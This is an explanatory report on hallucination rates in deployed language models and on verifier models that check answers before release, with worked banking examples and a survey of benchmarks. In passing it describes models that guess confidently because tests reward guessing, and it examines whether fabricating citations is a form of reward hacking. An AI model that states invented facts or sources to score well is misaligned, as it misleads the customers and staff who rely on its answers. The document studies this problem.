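# Hallucination rates in deployed language models and the use of verifier models to check high-stakes outputs

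## What is a hallucination, and what does a verifier model do?

A large language model is a program that writes text one word or part of a word at a time, picking each from the likely continuations of the text so far. Banks use these models to summarise customer files, law firms use them to search for precedents, and help desks use them to answer the public. Some of the output is wrong but reads as fluently and sounds as precise as the rest. These wrong statements are commonly called hallucinations.

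A hallucination is a statement that a language model presents as true although it is false or unsupported by the material supplied to the model. One remedy is a second model, called a verifier, which scores each answer before anyone sees it so that the firm using the model can hold back the doubtful ones. How much that helps depends a good deal on which kind of hallucination the firm is worried about.

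### Unsupported claims and factual errors

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term "hallucination" to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Summarisation researchers then used it for anything in a summary that the document did not support, even if it was true. Later, as models began to answer questions without a source document, it came to include any factual error. An answer can therefore be judged against either the source or the world. Suppose a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where Holmes lives, answers that he is fictional and has no real address. That answer is a hallucination when judged against the passage but correct when judged against the world.

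An *unsupported claim* fails the first standard because the supplied source does not back it, whether or not it is true. For example, a model summarising a customer's file for a loan officer might write that the customer has always paid on time when the file records two missed mortgage payments. Anyone with the file can catch this error without knowing anything else about the customer.

A *factual error* is a claim that is false about the world, whatever the source contains. For example, a customer asks a bank's chatbot whether she can cancel a loan, and it cites a nonexistent regulation that gives her sixty days to do so. In *Managing hallucination risk in LLM deployments at the EY organization*, Shoeibi, DeGange and colleagues name fabricated regulations as one of the dangers for EY, the accounting and consulting firm where they work.

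Unsupported claims and false claims overlap, but a claim can be one without the other. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) gives the example of a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, a detail missing from the reference text. That detail is unsupported but may well be true. Conversely, if a bank forgot to replace last year's fee schedule and its chatbot repeated the old fee, the claim would be fully supported but false. Even a perfect verifier would pass it if it only compared the answer with that schedule.

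Much of the literature uses a different pair of labels, *intrinsic* and *extrinsic*, but papers define them differently, which can mislead anyone comparing figures. Alansari and Luqman call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if it adds something that nobody can check against the source. Shoeibi and colleagues at EY use "intrinsic" for errors that arise inside the model. Their example of an extrinsic hallucination is a summary stating that the US drug regulator rejected a vaccine when the supplied article reported an approval. Under Alansari and Luqman's definition, that error is intrinsic because it contradicts the source. Researchers also disagree about whether claims that nobody can check are hallucinations. Liu and colleagues mark them as unknown and count only claims that are false according to the chosen reference. The older summarisation usage counts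 both contradicted claims and uncheckable ones.

Some definitions also depend on how confidently the model states the error. FINRA, which oversees US broker-dealers, describes hallucinations in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) as inaccurate or misleading information that the model presents as fact. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, applies this condition strictly, counting a wrong answer that expresses doubt as an error but not a hallucination. That seems sensible for research on overconfidence, but a bank may care less about the distinction, since a customer can also act on a hedged wrong answer.

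The source standard probably covers most daily work in finance. FINRA found that the most common use of generative AI among its member firms is summarising documents and extracting information from them, so there is always a document to check the output against.

### Why models hallucinate

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation in two parts, one for each stage of training.

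In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. With enough text, it learns to spell correctly because spelling follows patterns. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so if the date is missing from the training text, the model can't infer it from the rest. The model will still produce a date, because a date normally comes after "was born on". Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

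They make this precise by turning the language model into a classifier. Take a statement, look up the probability that the model assigns to it, and label it valid if the probability is above a cutoff. Now test those labels on a half-and-half mix of valid statements and random errors. The theorem links the model's performance on this test to the errors that it generates:

error rate of the generated text ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

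The middle term is small when there are many ways to be wrong, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures how much the model's probabilities differ from those of its training text at the cutoff, and pretraining reduces it towards zero. The model must therefore generate errors wherever valid and invalid statements are hard to tell apart, even if every sentence in its training text was true.

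For facts with no pattern, the bound implies that the hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who showed that the share of things seen only once in a sample is a good estimate of how much remains unseen.

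The bound applies to models fresh from pretraining, so it does not prove that deployed models must hallucinate. It would not hold for a model that answered "I don't know" to every question. Developers put every model through a second stage, post-training, partly to remove hallucinations, but many remain.

Kalai and colleagues blame hallucinations on the way language models are tested. Most of the well-known tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than *abstention*, or declining to answer. Developers choose between models by these scores, so they end up favoring models that guess. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's plain-language companion to the research, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini,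 got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy puts o4-mini first, even though it made almost three times as many errors.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper, supports the same conclusion with tests of four leading models from late 2025. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and disagreement counted as an abstention. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the reported scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 28% of questions to about 9%. Right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. A developer trying to maximize accuracy would therefore reject this safeguard, but a bank might welcome it because it reduces wrong answers.

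The statistical part of the explanation is a theorem under stated assumptions, but the part about incentives is harder to establish, because showing that tests reward guessing does not by itself show that the reward causes the guessing. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested for this causal link by using 900 questions to compare openly available models before and after post-training. Post-training raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. When asked for citations, the post-trained versions fabricated far more, while the base versions fabricated less, as one would expect if training had rewarded answers that look well sourced. But the rise was not concentrated where the incentive to fabricate should have been strongest, as Naboulsi had predicted it would be, and simply following the request for citations would explain much the same data. Naboulsi's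 answer to the title question is "possibly, but not proven", which seems right.

### From a question to a released answer

A customer might ask a bank's assistant what it costs to go overdrawn. The model that writes the answer is the *generator*. On its own, it would have to rely on whatever its training text contained about overdraft fees, possibly another bank's.

Most firms therefore use *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG. The system splits the bank's documents into short passages in advance, searches for passages relevant to the question, and gives them to the generator along with the question. The generator can then base its answer on these passages, and a checker can compare the answer with them. RAG reduces hallucinations but does not eliminate them, because the search may miss the right passage or the generator may misread it. Kalai and colleagues add that a model trained to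 guess may still do so when the search finds nothing.

A *verifier* is a separate model that scores the generator's answer before release. In a RAG system, it usually tests for *entailment*: a passage entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the passage is. "The overdraft fee is £6 a month" entails "going overdrawn costs money every month". It does not entail "students pay nothing", even if students do pay nothing. Some verifiers are models trained for this one task. Others are *LLM judges*, general-purpose language models prompted to grade another model's output. An LLM judge is quick to set up and can assess more than entailment, such as whether the answer addresses the question. But it also has the weaknesses of a language model, and Kalai and colleagues warn that such graders occasionally mark a wrong bluff as correct.

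The *release gate* is the rule that determines what happens to an answer based on its verifier score. For example, it might release answers that score 0.8 or more, send those between 0.5 and 0.8 to an employee, and replace the rest with an apology and a phone number. It could also return a low-scoring answer to the generator for a rewrite. The *threshold* is the score below which the gate holds an answer back.

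Four numbers describe how well the arrangement works. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong. The gate holds 80 of these, a *catch rate* of 80%, and 45 of the 900 correct answers, a *false-alarm rate* of 5%. It releases the other 875, a *yield* of 87.5%. Of those, 20 are wrong, so the *residual error rate*, the share of released answers that are wrong, is 2.3%.

Raising the threshold normally lowers both the residual error rate and the yield, so a vendor who quotes only the error rate leaves out the loss in yield. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) makes the same criticism of research papers, arguing that some claimed reductions in hallucination come merely from refusing more often. It adds that a model with respectable summary statistics may still have to abstain on a prohibitive share of questions to become highly reliable.

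A firm might want a small verifier mostly for practical reasons, even though a larger model would presumably judge better. The computation behind each word grows roughly in line with the size of the model, and a careful check may run the verifier once for every claim in every answer, so a large model quickly gets expensive. A small model is also faster, which matters when a customer is waiting. And it can run on the bank's own machines, which keeps customer files in-house and lets the bank decide when the model changes. Control over model changes has some regulatory relevance, since FINRA suggests that firms keep track of which model version they used and when.

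The theorem above offers only limited support for using a small verifier, even though it shows that generating valid text is in a certain sense harder than recognising it. The classifier in the theorem comes from the generator's own probabilities, so the result gives no assurance about a separate, smaller model. A birthday missing from the generator's training text is probably missing from the verifier's too. A small verifier's advantage is that it has a passage to check the output against. Without the passage, it is a weaker model checking a stronger one.

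### Wrong claims, wrong answers and incidents

"The system has a 1% error rate" can mean at least two things, and people often hear a third.

It may mean that 1% of individual *claims* are wrong. An answer, though, usually makes many claims. Kalai and colleagues suggest treating an open-ended response as an error if it contains one or more falsehoods, and Liu and colleagues likewise need only one false claim to call an output a hallucination. If a share *p* of claims is wrong and the errors are independent, the share of answers with at least one wrong claim among *n* is

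1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 1% and *n* at 20, that comes to 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

| Claims per answer | Answers with an error, if 1% of claims are wrong | Answers with an error, if 0.1% of claims are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 4.9% |

The formula's 18% figure assumes that claims go wrong independently, which is a strong assumption. If the search fetches the wrong customer's file, most of the claims in that answer will be wrong. If 1,000 answers contain 20 claims each and 200 of the 20,000 claims are wrong, the errors could be spread across 200 answers (20%) or confined to 10 (1%). The same claim error rate can therefore mean that anywhere from 1% to 20% of answers contain an error, and 18% is near the top of that range. Finding the rate for a given system requires counting the answers that contain errors.

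The verifier's mistakes also add up over many claims. If it wrongly flags 1% of correct claims, each independently of the others, and the bank holds any answer with a flagged claim, the bank will hold about 18% of the 20-claim answers in which every claim is correct.

An *incident* is a wrong output that reached a user or a decision and that somebody recorded as a failure. Suppose the bank's assistant writes 10,000 answers a month and 1,820 of them contain a wrong claim. The gate holds back 80% of those, so 364 go out. If customers or staff notice and report one in twenty, the log for the month contains 18 incidents. That is 0.18% of all answers, about a hundredth of the rate at which the generator produced faulty answers and a twentieth of the rate at which customers received them.

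The incident count would halve if people became half as likely to complain, and double if the assistant got twice as many questions, even if the quality of the answers stayed the same. Unlike the other two figures, incidents show which errors somebody thought mattered enough to write down. But to measure its error rate, a bank has to check a random sample of released answers, including those nobody complained about. It can do this only if it has kept the answers, and FINRA's report lists storing prompt and output logs among the practices for firms to consider.

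## How often do deployed models hallucinate, and why do the figures differ?

Published hallucination rates for recent models range from 4% to 92%. Both figures come from versions of the same benchmark, and neither is the share of answers that were wrong. Much of the spread comes from the testers' choices about whether to give the model a document to work from, which failures to count, what to divide the count by, and who grades the answers.

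### Answering from memory

The highest figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test of how much a model knows without looking anything up. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched it in November 2025. For the original version, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, drew 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources, on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and business. A grading model sorts each reply into one of four classes: correct, incorrect, partly correct or not attempted. The results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the headline figure as

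hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

This formula excludes the questions that the model answered correctly and gives the share of the rest that it answered wrongly. A model that answered 99 out of 100 questions correctly and guessed wrong on the last would therefore have a hallucination rate of 100%.

This hallucination rate is easy to misread because it is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly, not among all questions. When Google's Gemini 3 Flash got 91%, TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* warned readers that this did not mean 91% of its answers were false. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, defines the rate as wrong answers divided by all answers, but it reports an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of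 88% for one model, which is impossible under that definition because the two add up to 142%. Under the correct definition, the model missed 46% of the questions and gave a wrong answer to 88% of those, or about 40% of the total.

The same conversion works for any model on the board:

wrong answers ÷ all questions = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions |
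|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (September 2026) | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 67.2% | 72.6% | 23.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (November 2026 listing) | 68.4% | 70% | 22.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra (November 2026 listing) | 61.6% | 49.8% | 19.1% |

The September figures come from Artificial Analysis (2026) and show how misleading the headline rate can be when a model improves. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had a hallucination rate nine points higher than its predecessor's because it was readier to answer. As a share of all questions, its right and wrong answers each rose by about 1.8 points. Artificial Analysis also reported that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions. Right and wrong answers account for only 91%, so the other 2.4% were presumably partial answers, which count in the rate's denominator but not as hallucinations.

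OpenAI's models changed more. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. If Sol's accuracy was therefore around 58%, it answered about 39% of all questions wrongly, roughly twice Astra's share, so the error rate across all questions fell about as sharply as the hallucination rate.

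In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with a new one of 3,000 questions, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* warns against comparing the new scores directly with the old ones. Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting leads, with 79% correct and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model answered about 12% of the questions wrong. That implies a hallucination rate near 57%, because the rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions the model did not answer correctly.

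The lowest hallucination rate on the new set is 4%, for two of Google's Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon. Whatever their accuracy, they can't have answered more than about 4% of all questions wrongly, because the questions they missed are only part of the total. On wrong answers alone they beat Fable 5.2 easily. But a low rate can also come from declining nearly everything. Next on the list, at 8%, is LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that probably knows few of the answers and mostly doesn't try. Whether a bank should prefer 79% right with 12% wrong, or fewer wrong answers with more abstentions, depends on what happens after an abstention. If a member of staff picks up the question, the cautious model is probably the better choice.­

 

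Models have still improved a lot over the year. At the launch in November 2025, the best models had net scores only slightly above zero, so they gave about as many wrong answers as right ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The new question set can't explain the rise to 67, because it leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores.

Other organisations score the same kind of test differently. Google, which keeps the official leaderboard for SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, uses the harmonic mean of two numbers: the share of all questions answered correctly (plain accuracy) and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. The harmonic mean is an average that stays close to the lower number. The research institute Epoch AI also runs the test, but its *SimpleQA Verified* reports plain accuracy because it is easier to interpret. If a cautious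 model gets 54 of 100 questions right and 6 wrong and declines 40, while a bolder model answers all 100 and gets 67 right, Google's method gives them 67.5% and 67%, and plain accuracy gives them 54% and 67%.

| Measure | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (Epoch AI's choice) | 54% | 67% |
| Harmonic mean (Google's choice) | 67.5% | 67% |
| Net score, as on AA-Omniscience | 48 | 34 |
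| Hallucination rate, as on AA-Omniscience | 13% | 100% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 6% | 33% |
| Wrong, out of answers given | 10% | 33% |

The bold model scores clearly higher on accuracy, the two tie on Google's measure, and the cautious model does better on everything else. For a firm that releases answers without a verifier, the last row is the residual error rate.

Changes to instructions or grading can also affect scores. In August 2026 Epoch AI began adding an instruction not to abstain and retired the scores it had measured without one. That makes accuracy easier to compare across models but removes abstention, the behaviour a bank would most want to encourage. When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated the grading of several tests in August, including AA-Omniscience, scores rose slightly although the models were the same.

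A model may also have seen the test questions in training. Epoch AI suspects this of one model, Qwen3-Max-Instruct, on SimpleQA Verified. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on public and private questions from the new AA-Omniscience set and found an average difference of only 0.2 points, so leaked questions probably don't distort that leaderboard much.

### Answering from a document

Most work in a bank or law firm starts from a document, so recall tests are a poor guide to it. Vectara, which sells retrieval software, runs a leaderboard closer to that work. Each model is asked to summarise a set of articles. A detection model called HHEM then scores each summary between 0 and 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

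Vectara's hallucination rate is the share of summaries that contain claims the article doesn't support, excluding articles the model did not summarise. A summary with one invented detail counts the same as one with ten. The test does not check for factual errors. Vectara's percentages therefore measure something quite different from AA-Omniscience's, although both are called "hallucination rates".

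In late 2025 Vectara introduced a harder set of articles. The comparison site Suprmind lists OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with a hallucination rate of 2.0% on the old set and 5.6% on the new one. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives the same model 11.94%. FaithJudge is an LLM judge that sees human-labelled examples of hallucinations before it grades, and its leaderboard includes answering questions from articles as well as summarising them. All three rates measure how often the model departs from a supplied text, yet the highest is about six times the lowest. Both the tasks and the graders differ, so these figures can't show how much of the gap comes from each.

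Hallucination rates for models on the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* ranged from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B. Newer models have since replaced nearly all of them, so these rates mainly reflect the state of models in 2025.

Long professional documents are harder than articles. GDP.pdf, a test from the data company Surge AI, has 100 tasks in ten professional domains, based on 4,592 pages of source material. In the version that Artificial Analysis runs, a model receives the full text and attempts each task five times, and an LLM judge checks each answer against a list of criteria. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra met every criterion on 31% of attempts, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

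Astra did not necessarily hallucinate on the other 69%, because an answer can also fail by leaving something out. The tasks have nearly 13 criteria each on average, and a model that met each criterion 91% of the time, independently of the rest, would meet all of them on only about 31% of attempts. Still, some users need a complete and correct reading of a long filing, and even a very strong model usually fails to provide one.

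### Mixed scores and a developer's own traffic

Google's FACTS leaderboard combines four kinds of test: answering from memory, answering with a search tool, staying faithful to a supplied document and answering questions about images. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score, 68.8%, when the leaderboard launched in December 2025. Models generally scored lowest on the image questions.

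The remaining 31.2% mixes different failures on different tasks, and a model that declines a question has not got a fact wrong. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, an AI-written summary for journalists, therefore overstated the result when it claimed that the best models get facts wrong about a third of the time. The total also covers tasks that some users don't need. A bank that uses a model only to summarise loan files, for example, has little reason to care how well it reads photographs. Scores on the individual tests are more informative. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was 55% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on the search test and 35% lower on the memory test.

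Developers can measure errors on the questions people actually ask, which outside testers can't do. For its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), OpenAI took prompts representative of ChatGPT traffic, let the models browse the web, and used a grading model with web access to check the claims in each answer. For GPT-5 with extended reasoning, 4.5% of claims contained an error, compared with 12.7% for the earlier reasoning model o3. At least one major error appeared in 4.8% of GPT-5's answers, compared with 22.0% of o3's.

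The two GPT-5 figures count different errors. The first is the share of claims with a minor or major error, while the second is the share of answers with at least one major error. This explains why the second figure isn't much higher than the first, even though an answer with several claims should go wrong more often than a single claim. Neither figure measures how many answers contain any error at all.

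These are probably the most relevant of the developer figures, because the prompts resemble real use. But they cover all ChatGPT users, whose questions about recipes and homework have little in common with a mortgage desk's. They also come from a test designed by the company that sells the model.

### Tests of products in use

A product adds search, documents and instructions to a model, so its error rate can differ considerably from the model's own. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on over 200 legal questions, with answers graded by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 working without a legal database.

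The rate here also depends on which answers are counted. One of the tools, Ask Practical Law AI, was near the bottom of that range, at about 17%, but it gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions. More than 40% of its complete answers were therefore hallucinations, so a lawyer who relied only on those would have encountered hallucinations far more often than the 17% figure suggests.

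Those tests took place in 2024, and the tools and their underlying models have changed since. Newer legal tests treat hallucinations more strictly. In the current version of Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, Artificial Analysis checks each piece of work against the source documents and gives no credit if it finds a material hallucination, even when the work meets every other criterion.

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, October 2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. They found a significant problem in 45% of answers. People tend to quote this figure, but it includes poor sourcing, which affected 31%. Major accuracy problems, such as invented details and outdated information, affected 20%, and this figure is closer to a hallucination rate.

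In a more recent test, 14% of the answers that seven chatbots gave about voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated, according to NPR's "AI chatbots are becoming political advisers" (November 2026). Error rates ranged from one in ten for ChatGPT to one in three for Claude. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit that ran the test said it got comparable results on the web interface. The dispute matters to any firm that builds its own assistant, since firms usually reach a model through the developer interface.

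These field tests give higher rates than one might expect from summarisation leaderboards, for two plausible reasons. A product has to find the right material before it can report it accurately. The testers also chose questions where mistakes seemed likely or important, which are probably harder than the questions people ordinarily ask.

### The rate in one firm's own traffic

None of these figures measures how often a particular bank's assistant gives wrong answers. The bank's mix of questions alone can change that rate severalfold. Suppose an assistant gets 1% of routine questions wrong and 20% of unusual ones. If one question in ten is unusual, its overall error rate is 2.9%. If three in ten are, the rate is 6.7%, with the same model and documents.

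The bank's set-up also matters. When Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5.1, a default setting sent requests that triggered a safety filter to one of two other Claude models. Those two models produced about 4% of the output across its main set of tests, so a benchmark result published under one model's name can include output from others. A bank might choose a different setting, a cheaper effort level or a different search system, and its documents will certainly differ.

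Financial tables need their own test because a summary can read well with one wrong figure in it. *FAITH* (Zhang et al., 2025) describes a method that a bank could adapt. It hides numbers in the text of S&P 500 companies' annual reports and has models recover them from the tables in the same report. A model can read some of these numbers directly from a table but has to calculate others. The hidden number is the answer key, so nobody has to write questions or debate whether an answer is correct. With public reports, a model may remember a famous company's revenue from training. A bank's internal reports would mostly avoid that problem.

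For free-text answers, the bank would still need people to check a random sample, and a small sample is less conclusive than it seems. If reviewers check 300 answers and find no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%, because at that rate a sample of 300 would contain no errors about one time in twenty. To measure a rate of around 2% to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, they would need to check roughly 750 answers. They would also need to repeat the check when the model, the documents or the customers' questions change.

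## How does a verifier score an answer before it is released?

A customer with a fixed-rate personal loan asks her bank's assistant whether she can pay it off early. The generator drafts three sentences: "Yes, you can pay off your loan early. There is a fee of 1% of the amount you repay early. It doesn't apply in the last 12 months." The generator had this passage from the bank's loan terms to work from:

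> The customer may repay a fixed-rate personal loan in full before the end of its term. The bank charges a fee of 1% of the amount repaid early, or 0.5% if the loan has 12 months or less left to run.

The third sentence is wrong. The fee halves in the last 12 months but doesn't disappear, so a customer who pays off £4,000 at that point will owe £20 that she didn't expect. The mistake is fairly hard to spot because the sentence has the same subject as the passage and much of the same wording.

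The example and its scores are invented, but the procedure is common. Shoeibi and colleagues describe much the same sequence for EY: extract the claims, find evidence for each, check whether the evidence entails it, and block or correct any claim that fails.

### Splitting the answer into claims

Nobody could check the third sentence on its own, because "it" might refer to anything. The system therefore rewrites the draft as claims that each stand alone:

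1. A customer can repay a fixed-rate personal loan in full before the end of its term.
2. The early-repayment fee on a fixed-rate personal loan is 1% of the amount repaid early.
3. The bank charges no early-repayment fee in the last 12 months of a fixed-rate personal loan.

A language model usually rewrites the answer as separate claims. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents a method called Claimify, which splits an answer into sentences and keeps the neighbouring sentences as context. A language model then removes anything that nobody could verify, such as "I hope this helps". Next, it looks for ambiguity, such as an unclear "they" or a sentence with two possible readings, and resolves it if most readers would agree on the meaning. Finally, it breaks each sentence into claims and puts any details it inferred in brackets.

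If Claimify can't resolve an ambiguity in a sentence, it drops the whole sentence, even if part of it is clear. That makes sense when the aim is to extract only reliable claims, but a release gate also needs a rule for sentences that yield no claims. If it lets them through, sentences too ambiguous to interpret are released unchecked.

Metropolitansky and Larson argue that missing context matters only if adding it would change the verdict. In their example, a man defends government regulation on a podcast about electric vehicles. If the claim says only that he supports government regulation, a checker might find that he opposes AI regulation and wrongly mark the claim false. Similarly, if claim 2 didn't mention the type of loan, the system might check it against the bank's mortgage terms.

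How finely to split sentences is less clear. A sentence saying that California and New York banned plastic bags contains two claims, but as Metropolitansky and Larson point out, it could be split further, down to "California exists". In *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a small fact-checking model of that name, Tang, Laban and Durrett tested whether splitting sentences into single facts helped. It made almost no difference when GPT-4 did the checking and slightly lowered the accuracy of their own best model. It also made checking two to four times as expensive.

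Scoring a long text as a whole seems to be a worse mistake. Zhang, Wang and Meng (2025), in *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model*, tested HHEM, the detection model behind Vectara's leaderboard. It caught 67% of hallucinations in short answers but only 32% of the summaries that contained one. Most sentences in a bad summary are correct, so a single score for the whole summary stays high. The two results suggest checking one sentence at a time by default, though finer splitting can help show a reviewer which part of a sentence failed.

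### Finding the evidence

Checking each claim against the passages the generator already had takes the least computation. But if the original search missed relevant evidence, the verifier will miss it too and may flag a true claim as unsupported. Shoeibi and colleagues describe an alternative, which is to turn each claim into a new search query. This can find better evidence, but the number of checks grows quickly. Tang and colleagues cite biographies of 110 to 150 words that contained 26 to 41 facts each. Checking every fact against five documents took 130 to 205 entailment checks per biography.

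Rewriting each claim so that it makes sense on its own probably matters most for these new searches. It did not improve accuracy in Tang and colleagues' tests, where each claim already came with its documents, but they still expect it to matter in RAG, because a search for "it doesn't apply in the last 12 months" is unlikely to find the right loan.

When there are several documents, the system needs a rule for combining their scores. Tang and colleagues score the claim against each document and keep the highest score, so one supporting document is enough. This works well if a single document contains all the evidence for the claim. But if the bank keeps the 1% fee in one document and the rule for the last 12 months in another, a sentence that correctly states both may not have full support in either document. The verifier will then raise a false alarm unless the system joins the passages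 first.

Conflicting documents are more dangerous. Suppose the search also returns last year's terms, under which repayment in the last 12 months was free. Claim 3 would get a high score from the old document, and the current terms would not lower that score. The bank has to remove outdated documents or rank them lower before scoring, because the highest-score rule treats old and current documents alike.

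### Turning a claim and a passage into a score

One might hope to catch the error just by comparing figures. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, find the most relevant stretch of text for each name, number or noun phrase in an answer. One of their measures is the overlap between the numbers on each side:

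overlap = numbers that appear in both ÷ numbers that appear in either

The sentence about the fee contains the numbers 1, 0.5 and 12. Claim 2 contains only 1 and claim 3 contains only 12, so each has an overlap of one third, even though claim 2 is right and claim 3 is wrong. Jia and colleagues therefore combine number overlap with measures of wording and meaning, and with a check for contradictions.

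An *entailment classifier* takes the passage and the claim together as one input, so it can account for how the words relate. In an example from Vectara's model card for an early version of HHEM (*hallucination evaluation model*), the passage says that Mark Wahlberg was a fan of Manny, and the claim says that Manny was a fan of Mark Wahlberg. The claim scores close to zero even though it uses the same words as the passage.

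Some classifiers have three outputs: the passage entails the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. *Span-Level Hallucination Detection for LLM-Generated Answers* (2025) uses a classifier of this kind. MiniCheck merges the last two outcomes into "unsupported". A bank might prefer to keep the two separate, because a contradiction suggests that the generator misread the passage, while a neutral result may only mean that another search is needed.

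With two outcomes, the model produces a raw score *a* for "supported" and a raw score *b* for "unsupported". A standard formula called the softmax turns them into a probability:

probability of "supported" = eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b))

The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, and is 0.5 when they are equal. For claim 3, suppose the model gives 1 to "supported" and 3 to "unsupported". The gap is 1 − 3 = −2, and the probability is 1 ÷ (1 + e²), or 0.12. For claim 2, a gap of +3 gives 0.95. *HHEM-2.1-Open (ONNX)*, a converted version of a later HHEM model, applies this formula to two outputs. The early version had a single output, which replaces the gap in the second form of the formula.

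The result is a number between 0 and 1, but it may not be a reliable probability. According to the model card for nutrientdocs' *grounding-en*, an entailment classifier for document text and tables, training tends to make raw scores overconfident, so fewer than 95% of the claims that score 0.95 may be supported. To interpret the scores, the bank has to compare them with the results of human checks on the same claims and adjust the scale if necessary.

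### Small fact-checkers trained on synthetic errors

A classifier learns from examples, but older entailment datasets are a poor match for the errors language models make. A generated sentence may combine several facts, each depending on a different part of a document. Having people label enough real errors of this kind is expensive, so Tang and colleagues used GPT-4 to create artificial ones to train MiniCheck.

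One of their methods starts with a claim written by a person and splits it into facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when taken together. If the fact is that Ms Shah would pay a 0.5% fee, the sentences might be "Loans with a year or less to run carry a 0.5% fee" and "Ms Shah's loan has eight months left". GPT-4 then writes a document that includes every pair and so supports the claim. It also writes versions that each leave out one sentence from a pair. The researchers keep such a version as an example of missing support only if GPT-4 checks it and finds that the fact no longer follows.

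The other method starts with real documents, so that the training text is more like the text the model will process in use. GPT-4 summarises part of a document in one sentence. The researchers then delete sentences from that part, one at a time, and record which facts in the summary the remaining text still supports.

Both methods produce nearly identical documents with opposite labels. A model can't tell them apart by checking whether the claim and the document share a topic, so it has to learn which details matter. The researchers combined 14,000 of these examples with 21,000 hard ones from an existing dataset and trained several small models. The best has 770 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and checks claims for less than a four-hundredth of GPT-4's cost.

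Later models mostly keep this approach but change the training errors or the form of the output:

- Bespoke Labs' *Llama-3.1-Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B* is a larger version, with 7 billion parameters, that checks one sentence at a time. It can take a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) without splitting it.
- ClearCheck, from *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), adds about 25,000 synthetic examples that require several steps of reasoning. It can give a verdict directly or reason first.
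- *InFi-Check* (2026) links each sentence of a claim to the evidence for it, then creates nine faulty versions, one for each way of introducing an error. The aim is a checker that can identify the kind of error as well as its presence.

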